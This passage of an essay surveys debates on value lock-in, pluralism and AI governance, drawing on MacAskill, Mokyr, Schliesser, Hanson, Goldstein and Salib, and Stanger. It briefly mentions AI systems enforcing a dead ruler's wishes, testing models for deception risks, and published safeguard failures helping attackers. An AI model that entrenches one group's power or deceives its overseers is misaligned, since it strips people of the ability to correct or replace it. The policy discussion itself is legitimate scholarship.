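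Mokyr still believes that competition between nations encourages discovery, and cites Gibbon, Hume and the American reaction to Sputnik. But he calls it "a knife-edge problem" and gives August 1914 as an example of how it can end. He counts only 60 to 70 years without a major conflict in Europe between 1500 and 2000. He does not explain in any of his four conditions how rivals can avoid war. He also doubts that political institutions can adapt quickly enough to accelerating technology. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) quotes the published lecture, which ends with a similar doubt about whether institutions will respond in time to climate change and ageing populations.

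### MacAskill on experiments and lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill worries more that one side will win and end the rivalry. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compares society to molten glass that may soon set. His historical example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, when rival philosophies competed in ancient China before its culture became more rigid. AI could bring about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. Software can be copied exactly and run indefinitely, so a ruler could have AI systems enforce his wishes long after his death.

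MacAskill therefore wants political experiments, more cultural diversity and enough free speech for better moral ideas to spread. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, so today's Western values should not be locked in either. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think that most moral visions that are unusual will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as opposition to slavery was.

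MacAskill suggests building charter cities to try out different policies and forms of government. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) includes these among projects it calls quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive. MacAskill also accepts that some institutions must be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in of values. If lock-in is coming anyway, he prefers values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). But a review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that openness is itself a controversial value and that future generations may regret it.

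*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) explains how a short period of dominance could become permanent. A world government that is secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. The probability that it lasts forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 0.81. If the chance stayed at 10% in every period, the government would eventually fall, so its permanence depends on the risk shrinking fast enough. No past regime has achieved this, but none had AI to help.

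One of MacAskill's remedies is to make new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill concedes that each renewal could set off an expensive struggle for influence.

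MacAskill also prefers a coalition of democracies to any one country building superintelligence alone. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that any single democracy might turn authoritarian, but that five were unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, the probability that all five would turn is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. The probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, so the coalition's safety depends on whether the other members can restrain one that does. The risks would also not be independent, because the same technology would help plotters in all five countries. Some people called the plan a nightmare because it might require shutting down every competitor, and MacAskill admitted to "a huge tension" with his support for dispersed power.

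*The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, estimates how many people should share power. If one person in 10,000 holds some rare but valuable moral view, the chance that at least one of *N* powerholders has it is 1 − 0.9999^*N*. That is 0.1% for ten powerholders and 63% for 10,000. But adding powerholders also raises the chance of including someone who would destroy everything. The essay's simple models favour between 10,000 and a million powerholders, about as different from each other as randomly chosen people. These figures depend heavily on guesswork, and the essay suggests the best number is probably higher, because the models omit other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. Its more useful suggestion for AI is that the first ten to a hundred powerholders provide most of the benefit of being challenged by equals.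 A dozen companies could provide some of that benefit, but much less if their leaders all came from the same background.

### Schliesser and Hanson reply

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was also the Warring States period. He sees the same combination of political division, constant war and lively thought in Renaissance Italy, and perhaps in the India of Kautilya, an ancient writer on statecraft. He concludes that the absence of empire is good for a plurality of values.

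Eric Schliesser, also a philosopher, does not think pluralism requires permanent war. Max Weber traced pluralism to the division of labour. Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi seem to have traced it to the variety of human passions, which flourish in democracies with free speech and no uniform education. Schliesser therefore thinks that anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain variety. He complains that MacAskill mentions institutional design but gives it no role in his argument, and treats technology as the cause of lock-in even though writing, itself a technology, led to far more varied ideas.

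This is a fair criticism, but Schliesser does not say which institutions would do the job, and his three examples all involve war. He also dismisses one lock-in scenario as utopian because it assumes the great powers will agree to set up a common institution. But conquest would not need their agreement, and MacAskill thinks it may be the most likely route to a single value system.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze the world's values, and faster than competition would. He is responding to MacAskill, who fears that unrestrained competition would select for aggressive ideologies and so considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson's objection also applies with some force to the coalition of democracies.

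### *Liberalism Forever*

In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argued in *Liberalism Forever* that the institutions Schliesser was asking about already exist. They defended markets and democracy as the best way to govern even a distant future full of AI and space colonies. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* had made a similar argument about MacAskill's book, noting that the great gains in health, wealth and morals came only after free speech, religious tolerance and the rule of law.

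Goldstein and Salib observe that a leading account of AI lock-in assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one from emerging. They also see no reason why groups in a liberal society would accept an unbreakable AI-enforced bargain when they already have contracts and laws of varying duration.

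They think that exchange with others should improve people's values. A visionary can keep his beliefs pure by retreating to the desert, but he may die without followers. If he preaches to strangers instead, they may persuade him. They admit that exchange improves values only if it is open and favours true ideas over catchy ones. However, pluralism is not their main aim. They suspect that a good future might be compatible with value lock-in, because markets can serve selfish people well.

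Critics call MacAskill's proposals "faint-heartedly liberal". One is *viatopia*, a society with an expected value of at least half that of the best feasible future. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10% of the maximum, yet only the coup could produce a viatopia. The example exposes a flaw in the definition, but it is not a fair guide to what MacAskill would do, because he wants power dispersed and has proposed measures against this kind of coup.

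Goldstein and Salib's criticism of the *long reflection* is more damaging. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that humanity might spend centuries working out what it values before it does anything irreversible. Growth of 3% a year would make the economy more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so Goldstein and Salib ask whether society would have to stop growing to reflect. If not, they ask how the proposal differs from the debate liberal societies already have.

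One proposal is to adapt existing institutions rather than replace them. For example, someone who could cheaply create AI voters could buy an election, so a constitution might cap the AI share of the vote, limit how fast AIs reproduce, or require some random variation in the political views of new ones. The last idea is the most interesting for pluralism because today's models are so alike, though somebody would have to choose the range of views.

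The weakness of *Liberalism Forever* is that it mostly considers what happens if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies. American voters cannot remove a Chinese leader, and a country's constitutional checks do little to govern its dealings with other countries.

### Six practical measures

Free movement would give AI researchers the kind of refuge that Christian Wolff found in Marburg. Its supporters include Mokyr and the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Frey's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley, where engineers moved between start-ups, with Zelenograd, a Soviet imitation near Moscow that officials ran from the centre. He blames non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining or founding a rival, for slowing this movement in America today. The comparison concerns innovation, and California differed from the Soviet Union in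 many other ways. Free movement can also draw researchers away from a refuge. MacAskill lists attracting Chinese AI talent as one way for the United States to stay ahead.

Publishing safety research would let foreign critics check it. MacAskill recommends transparency that would help third parties notice emerging risks, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining loss suggests that rivals will criticise each other's figures in public. But a detailed account of how a safeguard fails also helps attackers defeat it. Companies could use that danger as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they were doing so.

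Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop copies from circulating, as the surviving copies of DeepSeek's R1 show. *When Gatekeepers Panic*, a newsletter essay sympathetic to open models, compares attempts to restrict them with Pope Clement XIII's 1759 order that Catholics surrender their copies of the *Encyclopédie* for burning. The comparison is weakest for the most capable models. Such a model might help a user fix a failed experiment with a pathogen, which an encyclopaedia cannot do, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterward.

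In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) proposes a federation of libraries and other civic groups, each running a small AI system answerable to its community. A county historical society, for example, might run one trained on old deeds and newspapers, with limited computing power and a charter that expires after three years. This would decentralise the supply side of the market for ideas while universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing. America's roughly 9,000 public libraries already share catalogues without a company in control, which is some evidence that such a federation could govern itself.

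Stanger estimates that the full federal version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or about 2% of what the industry spends on infrastructure. That is unlikely to pay for many independent frontier models, so most libraries would presumably adapt an existing one. If 9,000 libraries used the same model, they would give much the same answers despite having separate governing boards.

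Access to foreign models would let people compare answers from their own country's models with those from a neighbour's. This is useful mainly on political subjects, where models differ most. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off Chinese models, though probably more because of price than to compare answers. A user who consults only one foreign model may exchange one government's propaganda for another's.

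Finally, Stanger wants users to be able to take their accumulated history with them when they change provider, as they would keep a phone number. Today, months of conversations and corrections stay with the company. Portability would give ordinary users a small version of the exile's power to leave. Phone numbers show that such transfers are possible, but phone customers expect every company to connect the same calls. AI users may switch because they want different answers, and may find that the next model gives the same ones.

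### Separating dissent from danger

A tool that gets a banned essay past a censor can also carry instructions for a weapon or another government's propaganda. Dissent survived in Europe partly because the authorities could not coordinate, but governments must coordinate to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation.

Suppose that ten countries filter what AI models may provide, and that each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ideas and wrongly allows 5% of dangerous capabilities. They can either share one filter or use separate filters that make mistakes independently.

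| | One common filter | Ten separate filters |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless idea is blocked everywhere | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| A dangerous capability is available somewhere | 5% | 40% |

Separate filters are far better for dissent than a common filter, but far worse for security. The table understates the danger of a common filter, because real governments also block ideas on purpose. One answer is for countries to coordinate only on a few capabilities that nearly everyone fears, and to differ on the rest.

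Stanger's version of this is *tiering*. Users would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else would stay open. To protect users, operators could prove what software their machines run without reading what people do on them. Apple already offers something like this. But a dissident scientist may not want the authorities to know that she even applied for access, and nobody checks identity when a model runs on a private computer.

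Someone also has to decide what belongs in the top tier. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency selects these models using classified tests. China's internet regulator also reviews models before release and negotiates the real terms in private. When the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a government objected to a model's knowledge of pathogens or to its opinions.

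In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Stanger prefers this to improvised intervention but distrusts industry-funded bodies. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

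MacAskill wants people in autocracies to have hard-to-censor tools for communication and planning, along with export controls and strong security against model theft. These measures would let speech spread while restricting AI systems, which is appealing because people can argue about politics without a frontier model. But a small model fits on a memory stick, so a tool that gets text past censors could also carry model weights. Controls that keep Chinese citizens from using American models may also leave them with only censored ones.

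Delaying publication holds knowledge back while it could do harm and releases it later, when it can be useful. Shafi Goldwasser supports this kind of careful disclosure for cryptographic flaws. Delay fails if nobody sets a date for publication.

Propaganda is harder to handle, because what one government calls propaganda may be seen as dissent in another country. Stanger proposes that AI systems show the sources for every answer and let users correct errors. She points to Taiwan, where 447 citizens chosen to reflect the population discussed deepfake investment scams in 2024, and nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. But almost everyone opposes scams, and a panel on Taiwan's relationship with China would presumably have found it harder to agree. Showing sources would help readers notice that an answer about Xinjiang relied on state media,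 but it would not reveal what a model had left out.

A short public list of forbidden capabilities looks like the least bad arrangement. Lists of forbidden things tend to grow, as the Inquisition's list of forbidden books did in 1559, so it would be worth applying MacAskill's expiry dates to this one.

### Which histories the authors use

Only some of these writers treat Europe's divided states as important evidence. According to The Arts Fuse's *Book Review*, Frey's *How Progress Ends* credits the divided states with encouraging intellectual diversity, and adds that dissenters could migrate and their ideas could circulate within a shared culture and religion. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a newsletter essay, applies Mokyr's work to AI and asks who will have access to the knowledge AI produces.

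| Author | Main historical cases | Use of Europe's political division |
|---|---|---|
| Mokyr | Europe from 1450 to 1750, August 1914 | Central |
| Frey | Soviet Union, Japan, postwar Europe | In his book, not his article |
| Schliesser | Warring States China, Renaissance Italy, Kautilya's India | Italy only |
| MacAskill | Hundred Schools of Thought, religious and political purges | None, though some of the purges were European |
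| Goldstein and Salib | Industrialisation and Marx's failed predictions | None |
| Stanger | American Constitution, East India Company, arms control | None |

One of the purges MacAskill describes fits poorly with the theory that Europe's divisions protected dissent. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The continent already had many rulers and a common learned language, but enough of the authorities agreed to suppress the Cathars.
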